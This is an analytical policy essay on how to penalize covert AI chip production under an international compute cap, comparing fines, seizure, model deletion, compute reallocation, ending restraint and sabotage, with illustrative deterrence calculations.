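Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that fines should depend on harm because authorities make mistakes. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from an act and the authority estimates the gain at $950. A fine of $950 leaves a profit of $50, so the person goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the authority bases the fine on its estimate of the harm, and the harm is much greater than the gain, even a large underestimate leaves the fine high enough to deter.

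They calculate the effect of such errors for a million people whose gains and harms vary independently between $1 and $100. The authority penalizes those whose act seems to cause more harm than gain, and people know in advance what mistakes it will make. If it misjudges both gain and harm by at most $1, fines equal to the gain reduce social welfare by 32 per cent compared with perfect enforcement, while fines equal to the harm reduce it by less than 1 per cent. If the error in harm can reach $25, harm-based fines reduce welfare by only 4 per cent.

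The argument applies to a covert fab even if the enforcer adjusts the fine for late discovery. If the enforcer estimates the $25,000 gain per chip at $23,000 and multiplies by 1.71, the fine is $39,300 and the fab keeps an expected profit of $2,000 per chip. At 10,000 chips a year, that is $20 million a year.

Harm-based fines do well in this calculation because the authority's estimate of harm is never far off. Polinsky and Shavell show that when offenders can anticipate the errors, basing fines on harm is better only if the largest possible error is small enough. For AI chips it could be enormous. Suppose 100,000 covert chips raise the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If they raise it by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $100,000 per chip. At one in ten it is $10 million per chip, and at one in 100,000 it is $1,000, far less than the fab's gain. These numbers are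 invented, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them. The harm would probably not be proportional to the number of chips either, since a small cluster might be harmless and a large one decisive. A fine equal to the estimated harm would also leave a fab with a profit from breaking the cap whenever its gain was larger than the estimate.

Polinsky and Shavell concede that gain can be easier to calculate than harm, and suggest that a fine equal to the gain plus a safety margin might sometimes work better. If the enforcer's estimate of a fab's profit could be up to 20 per cent too low, the fine should be a quarter higher, or $53,400 instead of $42,700. A fine based on the sale price already has a margin built in, because the price includes the production cost. Multiplying the $30,000 price by 1.71 gives $51,300, which is enough at a λ of 0.25 even if the enforcer knows nothing about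 the fab's costs. Harm is still a good reason to choose a generous margin, even though the fine cannot be calculated from it.

### What an enforcer must know years later

| Measure | What the enforcer has to establish | What makes it hard after several years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | How many chips the fab made, their prices, and the costs it would have avoided by not making them | The fab controls the cost records and decides how to assign shared costs |
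| Sale value | How many chips the fab made, and their price when new | Invoices may be false, and an operator that kept its chips has none |
| Seizure | Where the chips are now | Owners may have moved or scrapped them |
| Harm | What users did with the chips, and what would have happened without them | Records of use may be gone, and nobody can observe the alternative |

Sale value is the easiest of the three to record for later use. The body that administers the cap could publish a reference price for each chip model every quarter, and an enforcer could look it up a decade later without relying on the fab's invoices. The fine should be based on the price on the date of production. If the enforcer used the price on the day of discovery, a four-year-old chip that had depreciated at the faster rate would bring a fine of $14,800 instead of $60,000.

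A reference price would also cover operators that never sell their chips, and nobody would have to estimate δ. In the one-chip model, a legal buyer would pay up to $44,400 for the fast-depreciating chip and $133,300 for the slow one, so a fine of twice the price would be $88,900 or $266,700. These fines are well above the $40,300 and $76,900 needed to deter the operator when λ is 0.25. Real prices would reflect depreciation less exactly, because buyers can misjudge how long a chip will keep its value.

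The enforcer would still have to prove how many chips the fab made. If the surviving records covered only half of them, the fine on each proven chip would have to double.

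## Penalties aimed at the capability the chips gave

Fines and seizure take away money and hardware, but a state that made covert chips to build powerful AI might accept losing both if it could keep the AI. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) summarizes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished restorative responses, which bring back the military situation that existed before the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. He expected restoration to be a weak deterrent because a cheater gets ahead if it escapes detection and only returns to where it started if it is caught, which he described as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

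Disgorgement has the same weakness when some cheaters escape. But a state that values the agreement still loses something under restoration, because its rivals stop restraining themselves. Whether that loss is enough to deter cheating depends on how much of the cheater's new capability the response can counter, and how soon.

### What remains when the chips are gone

A trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte disk. An enforcer can delete the copies it finds but cannot prove that it has found them all.

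The model's advantage shrinks as others become able to build equally capable models. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After four years, a rival would need about 1/81 as much computation as the cheater used. This is a continuous rate of decline of 1.1 a year, three times the higher of the chip depreciation rates used here.

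The MIRI draft would ban the research that produces this trend. Suppose a covert project trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the draft's limit. With ordinary progress, others could match that model within the limit after about four years, but under an effective research ban they might never do so. A stricter agreement therefore helps the covert model keep its value, as it does with the chips.

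Research results are harder to take back than a model because people remember them, and they can be worth more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Results lose their competitive value as rivals learn them. In Gan's calibration, a trailing country closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, which would halve the gap in six and a half months. A covert project's results would presumably spread more slowly.

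Experienced staff also keep what they have learned, although their skills become outdated as methods change. An enforcer can only influence where they work next. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, which is few enough to keep track of. Their draft provides for interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

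The cheater may also have a strategic lead, meaning the time its rivals would need to catch up. Nobody can confiscate a lead, but other countries can offset it by slowing the cheater or moving faster themselves. It may also disappear without any response if they catch up on their current course. It could become permanent if the cheater uses it to gain military dominance before they catch up.

### Gan's model of the response window

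Gan's model of a pause in AI development estimates how quickly a response to cheating would have to come. The cheating it covers is secret AI research, not secret chip production. Its inputs are illustrative, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

One country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. Both pause work on making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the response window at the start of the pause.

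Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for full strategic control. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country (illustration) | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
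| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the leader discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. With a probability q of timely discovery, cheating does not pay if

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 0.32. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is therefore enough to deter a country that reasons this way. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

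A government that doubts its rival's judgement would want a lower success rate. Limiting it to 10 per cent would require a detection rate λ of 2.3 a year, or an average detection lag of about five months. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, each country would have to spend more than three times as much on monitoring as it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

Deterrence alone requires a λ of 0.38 at the start of the pause, slightly above the middle value of 0.3 for covert production at a declared fab. If 0.3 also applied to secret AI development, the chance of discovery within 12 months would be 26 per cent, too low to deter cheating.

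The window then shrinks because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A project that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window | λ needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.38 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.53 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.65 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.80 |

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the assumed cost, this limits λ to 0.67, which is too low to sustain cooperation once the window falls below 6.89 months. Cooperation therefore holds until month 18.9, or only until month 10.9 if the response takes two months to carry out. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the original date from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

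The threat to respond also has to be credible. In the table of payoffs, the leader prefers a race, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. If the other inputs stay the same, that preference reverses once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 per cent. The danger that justifies an agreement can therefore make the threat behind it less credible. Gan also tries the scenario's own risks, which are 80 per cent for an immediate race and 2.3 per cent for a completed three-year pause. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, but by month 10.4 the monitoring has become too expensive.

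The model's most questionable assumption may be that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because a state could exploit it militarily.

### How a production cap would change the window

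Growth in computing power is what shortens the window, and a production cap would limit that growth. Gan gives a formula for two equally capable countries that makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a breakout is decisive once a secret project has made as much progress as a full-speed programme normally makes in its first 12 months. After d months of the pause, the window is

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(12γ) − 1) × e^(−γd)],

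where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which Gan sets at half the growth rate of computing power. The table compares Gan's growth rate with the rates in the earlier invented example of different caps.

| Growth of computing power (illustration) | Window after 2 years | Cooperation holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months (Gan) | 3.9 months | 1 year |
| 25% a year (no cap) | 9.7 months | 5 years |
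| 13% a year (cap on number of chips) | 10.6 months | 9 years |
| 4% a year (cap on computing power) | 11.5 months | 28 years |

The longer periods suggest that an effective cap on computing power could almost stop the window from shrinking. They are not forecasts, though, because they extrapolate far beyond the three-year pause that Gan studies.

Better algorithms could undo much of this benefit. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the effect is the same as doubling the number of existing chips every seven or eight months, which is close to the growth rate Gan assumes. A production cap would therefore protect the window only if the parties also restricted research or kept its results from covert projects.

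Covert production affects the window too, because it gives one country computing power that the others don't have. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. Suppose the total stock is constant, and a cheater starts six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. If its covert cluster has 1 per cent of the computing power that the leader used for research, it works at a tenth of the leader's pace and needs five years to catch up. With 25 per cent, it needs one year.

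Under these assumptions, a λ of 0.3 is enough to deter a cheater whose covert cluster is smaller than about 15 per cent of the leader's research computing. This result does not apply to a cheater that starts level with the leader, because it has no gap to close.

### Deleting the models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The next was a settlement with Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models built "in whole or in part" with the data, and reported in January 2022 that it had done so. An FTC commissioner, quoted by the World Privacy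 Forum, said the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In earlier cases, the commission had let violators keep such algorithms.

For a chip agreement, the equivalent of that earlier leniency would be to seize the chips but let the cheater keep its models. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI models trained on data that companies had no right to use, explains why this kind of penalty would not deter. A company that only has to delete the data after its model has shipped keeps the main benefit of the violation. A deletion order under a chip cap should therefore cover the cheater's models and any models derived from them.

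Even after every copy of a model is deleted, the cheater still knows how to build it again. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert project spent 80 per cent of its computing power on experiments and 20 per cent on the final training run. Rebuilding the model would take only a fifth of the original computing power, because the project already knows which experiments worked. The penalty therefore needs to include seizing the chips as well as deleting the model.

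The FTC relies largely on companies' own word that they have complied with deletion orders. Its 2022 settlement with the weight-loss company WW required a sworn statement under penalty of perjury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that a court issuing a single deletion order may lack the access or expertise to check compliance, while an agency can develop both through continuing supervision. A sworn statement may work on managers who fear prison, but it would do little to stop a government that has already broken a treaty from lying about what it deleted.

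Inspectors could instead look for use of the model, since running it for many users takes many accelerators. This would not catch small-scale use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the one-terabyte model described above, fewer than the 16 at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

Deleting the model is one of the few responses that directly reduce the danger the cap was meant to prevent. The main risk is that inspectors who handle the model could copy it for their own governments, but they should be able to supervise the deletion without taking any storage devices away.

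An enforcer can also ban the use of a model without deleting it. The FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, in addition to ordering deletion. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) suggests using the "head-start" injunction from trade secret law, which would bar a model's use for as long as lawful development would have taken. If covert chips let a company finish a model 18 months early, it would have to wait 18 months after the finding before using it. This offsets the remaining lead, but the company keeps whatever it gained from the model before discovery, so it should also pay a fine. Under an indefinite pause, there is no lawful development to compare with, so the ban would have to last as long as the pause.

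### Opening the research to inspection

Inspectors could require a violator to hand over its training code and experimental records, and to make its researchers available for interviews. The violator would keep its knowledge, but other countries would learn how far it had got and how urgently they needed to respond. Scher and colleagues also propose placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations, which could make a second covert project harder to hide.

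Inspectors can test whether the records are complete by comparing them with the work the chips could have done. Suppose a covert line makes 10,000 accelerators a year for four years and each starts work as soon as it is finished. By the end of the fourth year, the chips could have done 80,000 chip-years of work, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year. If the experiments in the records account for only 50,000, the operator has to explain the other 30,000. Some chips may have been idle or served customers.

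Publishing all of the violator's research would do the most to eliminate its lead, but could increase the danger. Publishing a discovery on the scale of the transformer would make every existing chip more useful for building forbidden AI, including chips in countries outside the agreement. The violator should therefore disclose its capability research only to a small inspectorate and publish only its safety findings.

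Even limited disclosure gives rivals knowledge, because some of the inspectors would come from their governments. This helps offset the lead, but it also gives those governments a motive to make false accusations. Inspectors should therefore get access to research in stages, starting with computing logs and seeing methods only after they have established covert production.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require all AI research to be public. In one episode of the scenario, quoted in a critique of the plan, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice because the research is public. Under this rule, secrecy is itself a violation, and a covert project has a smaller private lead, though it can also read everyone else's results.

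### Extra computing power for compliant parties

Other countries can offset a violator's lead if they receive more computing power than the violator does. The cap's administrator could give them part of the violator's lawful share of production, so total production would not rise.

To offset the 80,000 chip-years in the example, the administrator could move 20,000 accelerators from the violator to its rival. Each year, the violator would lose 20,000 chip-years and the rival would gain as many, closing the gap by 40,000. After two years, both countries would have had the same total computing. Giving the rival the 40,000 seized chips would also close the gap in two years, but those chips would remain in service above the cap unless the administrator reduced later production to compensate.

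Compliance with this remedy is easier to check than with any other aimed at capability, because inspectors already track declared chips. But the remedy works less well when many countries are involved. If five rivals each wanted to match the violator's covert computing, the administrator would have to either take far more lawful production from the violator than it had gained covertly or let total production rise. A small state might not have enough lawful production to lose.

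Equal computing power does not guarantee equal capability either. Suppose the cheater has a six-month lead and must stop advancing after the finding. A rival with the same computing power the cheater had would need six months to catch up. With twice as much, it would still need 4.2 months under the square-root rule in Gan's model. Stopping the cheater's research therefore matters more than adding chips elsewhere.

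Extra allocations would suit a production cap that lets AI development continue. During a pause, the recipient could not use its new chips to catch up without ending its own pause. The chips would also leave it with more computing power if the agreement later failed.

Scher and colleagues' draft does not include this remedy. After a violation, its Executive Council may require more monitoring or restrictions, order a party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forceful measures. The draft does not list deleting models either, although the Council could perhaps treat that as a restriction on AI activities.

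### Ending restraint

If one party breaks the cap, the others could stop observing it. Iklé thought this restorative response would deter weakly, but Gan's model depends on it. The two views differ mainly on what the cheater loses. In Gan's example, a race is worth 1.5 less to the cheater than cooperation, so ending the agreement penalizes the cheater. It would not penalize a state that was about to leave anyway.

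The injured countries can respond by making extra chips without the violator's cooperation or any verification. But this would take at least three months, the time a wafer spends in the fab. By interpolation between Gan's figures, a three-month delay would end cooperation at about month seven of the pause instead of month 18.9. Countries could respond faster if they kept a sealed reserve of accelerators, but the reserve would also help any country that wanted to break out.

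The MIRI draft imposes a longer delay by requiring a party that wants to withdraw to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. These conditions make it harder for a cheater to leave. They also prevent a compliant country from lawfully resuming development within any of the windows in Gan's table, so the draft depends on its other enforcement measures.

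Ending restraint increases the danger more directly than any other peaceful response, because it removes the limit the agreement was meant to impose. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race from the start and 27 per cent if they first complete a 12-month pause with safety research. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but few supporters of a cap would dispute that racing from the start is more dangerous.

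Iklé believed that governments could deter violations only if they were evidently ready for a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of an arms race. He also expected injured countries to hesitate because they might not want to risk other long-term policies. A limited response might be more credible. The parties could agree in advance that after a finding of 40,000 covert chips, compliant countries may together make 40,000 extra until the violator gives up its covert chips. This would restore the balance with a much smaller increase in computing power, although it would not by itself penalize the cheater.

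### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Its example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert attacks that degrade a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally physical strikes and wider hostilities.

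Sabotage works best before a model is finished. An attack could corrupt the training data or damage the chips, but it cannot reliably destroy a finished model that someone has copied elsewhere. The attacker also has to find the project and strike within the same response window. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles and that underground ones would take several times as long to build. A large known project is therefore vulnerable, but a hidden cluster cannot be attacked until someone finds it.

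The attacker may not know whether covert sabotage has worked. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps disguise an attack. This unpredictability would also make it hard for the attacker to tell whether a run failed because of the sabotage or for ordinary reasons. Open attacks are easier to assess but more likely to provoke retaliation.

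The threat of sabotage may be more useful than sabotage itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections, because a government has less reason to fear an attack if it can show that its data centres only serve customers. Under a production cap, a country suspected of running a secret fab might admit inspectors for the same reason. Another government might respond to threats by hiding its projects better.

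The MIRI draft tries to limit the danger with rules. It allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, against projects aimed at developing superintelligence, but only as a last resort and only if they are necessary and proportionate. The acting state must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding that its own attack was unjustified.

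The critique of Plan A explains why these threats could be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Plan A would leave the United States and China able to destroy each other's computing power. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on chips might also attack for economic advantage and present it as enforcement. The critique objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before a country attacks. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

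Covert production would usually be weak grounds for an attack. Undeclared accelerators are evidence of a broken agreement, but a cheater might be using them to rent out computing power. Without strong evidence of a dangerous project, the risk of a wider conflict would likely exceed the danger from the chips.

### The case for stopping at profits

An enforcer can count chips and look up their price, but it has no comparable measure of capability. It would have to estimate what the violator could have built without the covert chips and how much of the violator's lead is due to them. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a year, and Gan's window is only a year or less. A government that disputed the estimate would therefore have a reasonable argument for refusing to comply.

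This problem is worse when the evidence comes from intelligence agencies. Roberts recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but failed to convince many allies. Estimates of a secret model's abilities would be harder to share and easier to doubt than a count of undeclared wafers.

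Some violators also have no capability to give up. A fab that sells covert chips has the money from the sale, but the buyer holds any models, so deleting files at the fab would accomplish nothing. Even the buyer may only have rented out the chips to ordinary customers. Roberts observes that countries seldom join in enforcement against cheating that does not threaten them, so a case of cheating for profit may attract support for a fine but not for anything riskier.

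These are good reasons to make a financial penalty the default, but not to rely on it alone when a state has used the chips for advanced AI research, because the state might consider the fine a reasonable price for the lead it gained. The fine should apply to every covert chip, and the additional remedies should depend on how much covert computing took place and who controlled it.

Inspectors can estimate the amount of computing. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 10²⁴ operations take 32 chip-years on H100s, so 80,000 chip-years would be enough for a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The parties could agree on a threshold above which they presume that the operator did forbidden research. The operator could rebut the presumption with customer records and computing logs. If it succeeded, it would pay the fine and lose the chips. If it failed, inspectors would examine its research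 and order it to delete its models and transfer part of its allocation to other parties. The parties would resort to ending restraint or using force only if a violator refused.

A fixed threshold would become too generous as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 3,000 chip-years would have to drop to about 1,000 after one year and 330 after two to give the same protection. The parties would have to review the threshold at least once a year, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

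## A worked test of a penalty schedule

Whether a penalty schedule deters cheating can depend entirely on who the cheater is. This section shows how by testing one hypothetical regime on two cheaters, a fab that wants money and a state that wants an AI lead. Inspectors find covert production at a rate λ of 0.25 a year, so the detection lag averages four years, and the cheater pays a fine two years after the finding. All the inputs are illustrative.

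### A fab that sells 100,000 chips

The fab secretly makes 100,000 chips for $10,000 each and sells them straight away for $50,000 each. It takes in $5 billion, spends $1 billion and gains $4 billion. If inspectors discover any of the batch, they discover all of it. The fab's discount rate ρ is 0.10, and it does not expect the agreement to collapse.

By the formula for a fab that sells its chips, each dollar of the fine is worth 0.25/0.35 × e^(−0.2), or 58.5 cents, on the day of the sale. The smallest fine that deters the fab is $4 billion / 0.585, or about $6.8 billion, which is $68,400 per chip.

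With a fine of $6.8 billion, the fab breaks even on average. It loses $1.1 billion in present value if inspectors make their finding after one year, and gains $1.9 billion if they take ten. It comes out ahead if they take longer than about 3.4 years, which happens 43 per cent of the time. Managers who like to gamble might accept those odds, so deterrence requires a fine of at least $6.8 billion.

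The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time and compares them with a fine of twice the sale value, which would be $10 billion. The last row combines three of the changes.

| Change (illustration) | Smallest fine that deters | Fab's expected result with a $10 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.8 billion | Loses $1.85 billion |
| Five-year look-back period | $8.3 billion | Loses $0.83 billion |
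| One batch in five undetectable | $8.5 billion | Loses $0.68 billion |
| ρ = 0.15 | $8.6 billion | Loses $0.63 billion |
| λ = 0.10 | $9.8 billion | Loses $0.09 billion |
| Collapse rate κ = 0.10 | $10.7 billion | Gains $0.28 billion |
| λ = 0.10, five-year look-back and κ = 0.10 | $23.0 billion | Gains $2.26 billion |

A penalty of twice the sale value is enough to deter cheating in every case that changes only one assumption, except the one where the fab thinks the agreement may collapse. With λ at 0.10, the margin is so thin that cheating would be profitable if each chip cost $9,000 to make instead of $10,000.

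The last row is the most worrying. The required fine rises to $23 billion because the three effects multiply; adding the separate increases would give only about $15 billion. An analyst who varies one input at a time could conclude that the $10 billion fine is roughly adequate, when it is less than half of what this pessimistic but possible combination requires.

The invented prices have little effect on the smallest deterrent fine. If each chip cost what Epoch AI estimates for a B200 and sold for $35,000, that fine would be 1.40 times the sale value, compared with 1.37 times in the example. With κ at 0.10, the multiples would be 2.19 and 2.15. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, so real margins are probably somewhat lower, which would reduce the multiple slightly.

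The amount the enforcer actually collects matters more. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) describes a penalty on a German engineering company whose Shanghai affiliate had caused the illegal transfer of about $2.8 million of equipment to China's largest chipmaker. The fine was 54 per cent of the value of the goods. At that ratio the covert fab would pay $2.7 billion and could expect a profit of $2.4 billion. A ceiling on fines could weaken deterrence in a similar way. If the agreement copied the European limit of 10 per cent of annual turnover, only a company with a turnover of at least $68 billion could owe the full $6.8 billion.

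### A state that keeps its chips

Suppose instead that a state makes the chips and uses them to catch up with the leading AI country. What counts now is whether the other country finds out within the response window, which in Gan's example shrinks from 12 months to 5.74 months over the first two years of a pause. With λ at 0.25, the chances of a finding in time are

1 − e^(−0.25 × 12/12) = 22 per cent, and

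1 − e^(−0.25 × 5.74/12) = 11 per cent.

Both are below the 32 per cent needed with Gan's payoffs, in which complying is worth 2.5 to the state. At the start of the pause, cheating is worth

0.22 × 1.0 + 0.78 × 3.2 = 2.71,

and after two years it is worth 2.95. The state does better by cheating at both dates, and its advantage from cheating grows.

The same regime can therefore deter the seller but not the state. The seller fears even a late discovery, because a fine in year ten still costs it money. A discovery after the window has closed makes no difference to the state, and 78 per cent of the discoveries that inspectors eventually make would come after the first 12 months.

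A larger fine could close the gap in theory. At the start of the pause, an expected loss of just 0.21 on Gan's scale would make the state indifferent. But no payment is due until two years after the finding, and by then a successful state might be too powerful for anyone to collect from.

The result is sensitive to the two countries' relative computing power and to what the follower expects from an open race. If the cheater had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, Gan calculates that it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The chance of timely discovery would then be 9 per cent even at the start. If the follower expected only 40 per cent of the strategic control in an open race, instead of half, both complying and racing would be worth less to it, while an unanswered advance would still be worth 3.2, so deterring it would take a 43 per cent chance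 of timely discovery.

Assuming a constant detection rate also makes the regime look more effective than it is. The next table instead uses the earlier three-stage model, in which each stage lasts 16 months on average.

| When the other country responds (illustration) | Chance within 12 months | Chance within 5.74 months | Chance within 12 months if every stage is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
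| At the first signal | 53% | 30% | 78% |
| At firm suspicion | 17% | 5% | 44% |
| At the official finding | 4% | 0.6% | 19% |

If the other country waits for the official finding, the regime hardly threatens the state. Even doubling the speed of every stage raises the chance to only 19 per cent.

### The changes that help most

In the case where κ is 0.10, a $10 billion fine is too small to deter the seller, because the smallest deterrent fine is $10.7 billion. Any one of four changes would bring that minimum below $10 billion.

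The required fine falls most, to $6.8 billion, if the penalty outlasts the agreement, so that national authorities keep investigating and collecting after a collapse. If they collected only on findings made before the collapse, the fine would still have to be $8.8 billion. Collecting on the day of the finding, for instance from a deposit, lowers the required fine to $7.2 billion, and doubling λ to 0.5 lowers it to $8.4 billion.

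Quick collection is probably the most practical of these. Governments may stop investigating once an agreement has failed, and doubling λ means paying for many more inspections. Exyte had to pay within 75 days to keep its American export privileges, according to Crowell & Moring. The same deadline would lower the covert fab's fine to $7.5 billion, nearly as far as a deposit would. But Exyte had admitted the violation, and a fab that contested the finding would probably take longer to pay.

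For the state, the ranking is quite different:

1. Responding earlier helps most. At the existing speed of detection, acting on the first signal raises the chance of a timely response from 4 to 53 per cent. But a first signal may be nothing more than a counting error, and in Gan's model the response is to restart AI development. Few governments would want to do that over a discrepancy in a memory count.
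2. Faster detection comes next, and it works best in combination with an earlier response. If every stage took half as long and the other country acted on firm suspicion, the chance would be 44 per cent, enough to deter at the start of the pause. After two years it would be only 16 per cent.
3. A longer window helps less. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the leader's research reaches the follower would lengthen the window from 12 to 14.9 months. With a constant λ of 0.25, the chance of timely discovery would rise from 22 to 27 per cent. The window would have to be 18.4 months for the existing detection rate to be enough.
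4. Making compliance more attractive has a similar effect. If both countries committed to the same verified safety research, Gan suggests that the risk of catastrophe under cooperation could fall by about a third. The chance of discovery needed to deter would then fall from 32 to 27 per cent. Together with the longer window, this would almost be enough at the start of the pause.

Limiting the growth of computing power belongs on the list for a different reason. It stops the window from shrinking. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection by Tom Davidson that the plan adds "dry tinder", meaning computing power that countries could quickly redirect to forbidden research if the rules broke down. A cap would leave less computing power to redirect. But preserving a 12-month window leaves the chance of discovery at 22 per cent, so the cap cannot replace better detection.

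Of these changes, only faster detection helps substantially against both cheaters. Quicker payment and a lasting debt can deter the seller even without faster detection, so an enforcer with a limited budget should probably concentrate its extra inspectors and intelligence on plants that a state could use for its own AI projects.

### Errors that make a schedule look too strong

Using the average detection lag of four years, instead of the full range of lags, gives a fine of $7.3 billion for the seller. Without a look-back period, this is higher than the correct fine of $6.8 billion. With a five-year look-back period, it is too low, because the average leaves out the findings that come after more than five years. The correct fine is then $8.3 billion, and a fab facing a fine of $7.3 billion could expect to make about $480 million.

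An analyst can spot this error by looking for a schedule that gives one lag and no spread. The 224 caught cartels that Harrington and Wei analysed lasted 5.8 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 years. Relative to the average, that spread is narrower than a constant rate implies but wider than three equal stages would produce. If covert chip production had the same relative spread around a four-year average, the chance of a finding within 12 months would be about 14 per cent, assuming a gamma distribution, which is commonly used for waiting times. Two regimes with the same average lag can therefore give a state very different odds of being discovered within the window, so a schedule meant to deter states should report those odds.

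A chip's accounting life can be equally misleading. Suppose an enforcer assumes that seizing chips will hurt a state at any point in their first six years, because cloud companies write off their chips over six years. With λ at 0.25, inspectors would find 78 per cent of covert clusters in that time. But IFP, an American think tank, observes that earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years. Inspectors would find only 63 per cent of clusters by then, so the enforcer would be counting many seizures that came after the chips had done their most important work.

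Under a cap, the same assumption could instead cause the enforcer to underestimate the gain. If a chip initially earns $20,000 a year and δ is 0.05, its operator would receive only 59 per cent of the chip's lifetime value in the first six years. In either case, a chip value that falls in a straight line to zero on a round date indicates the error. Comparing that line with rents for chips of the same age would reveal the mistake.

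Leaving out the enforcement delay lowers the seller's fine from $6.8 billion to $5.6 billion. If the fab paid that lower fine two years after the finding, it could expect to keep $725 million. A schedule makes this error if it gives a single date for the finding and the payment, or no dates at all. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about verifying AI agreements, uses a version of Becker's condition without dates. That is a useful shorthand, but a fine set with it would be far too low here. Because inspectors are certain to find the fab eventually, a fine of $4 billion would appear to be enough, but the fab would still expect to make $1.7 billion.

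Real cases can provide the missing dates, though not always both. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the $252 million Applied Materials penalty in February 2026. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that was worth about $167 million at the start of 2022, midway through the shipments. The delay therefore reduced the fine's present value from twice the transaction value to 1.3 times. The announcement does not say when officials discovered the shipments, so an analyst cannot tell how much of the wait was detection lag and how much was enforcement delay. An agreement should require its enforcers to record the dates of discovery and penalty for every case.

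The last error is to count the value of seized chips as a loss to the fab after it has sold them. Suppose a schedule combines a $5 billion fine with seizure of the 100,000 chips, valued at their $5 billion sale price. These add up to the $10 billion that deterred the fab in the original case, but the buyers now own the chips. Unless fear of seizure had already lowered the price they paid, the fab loses only the fine and can expect to make $1.1 billion.

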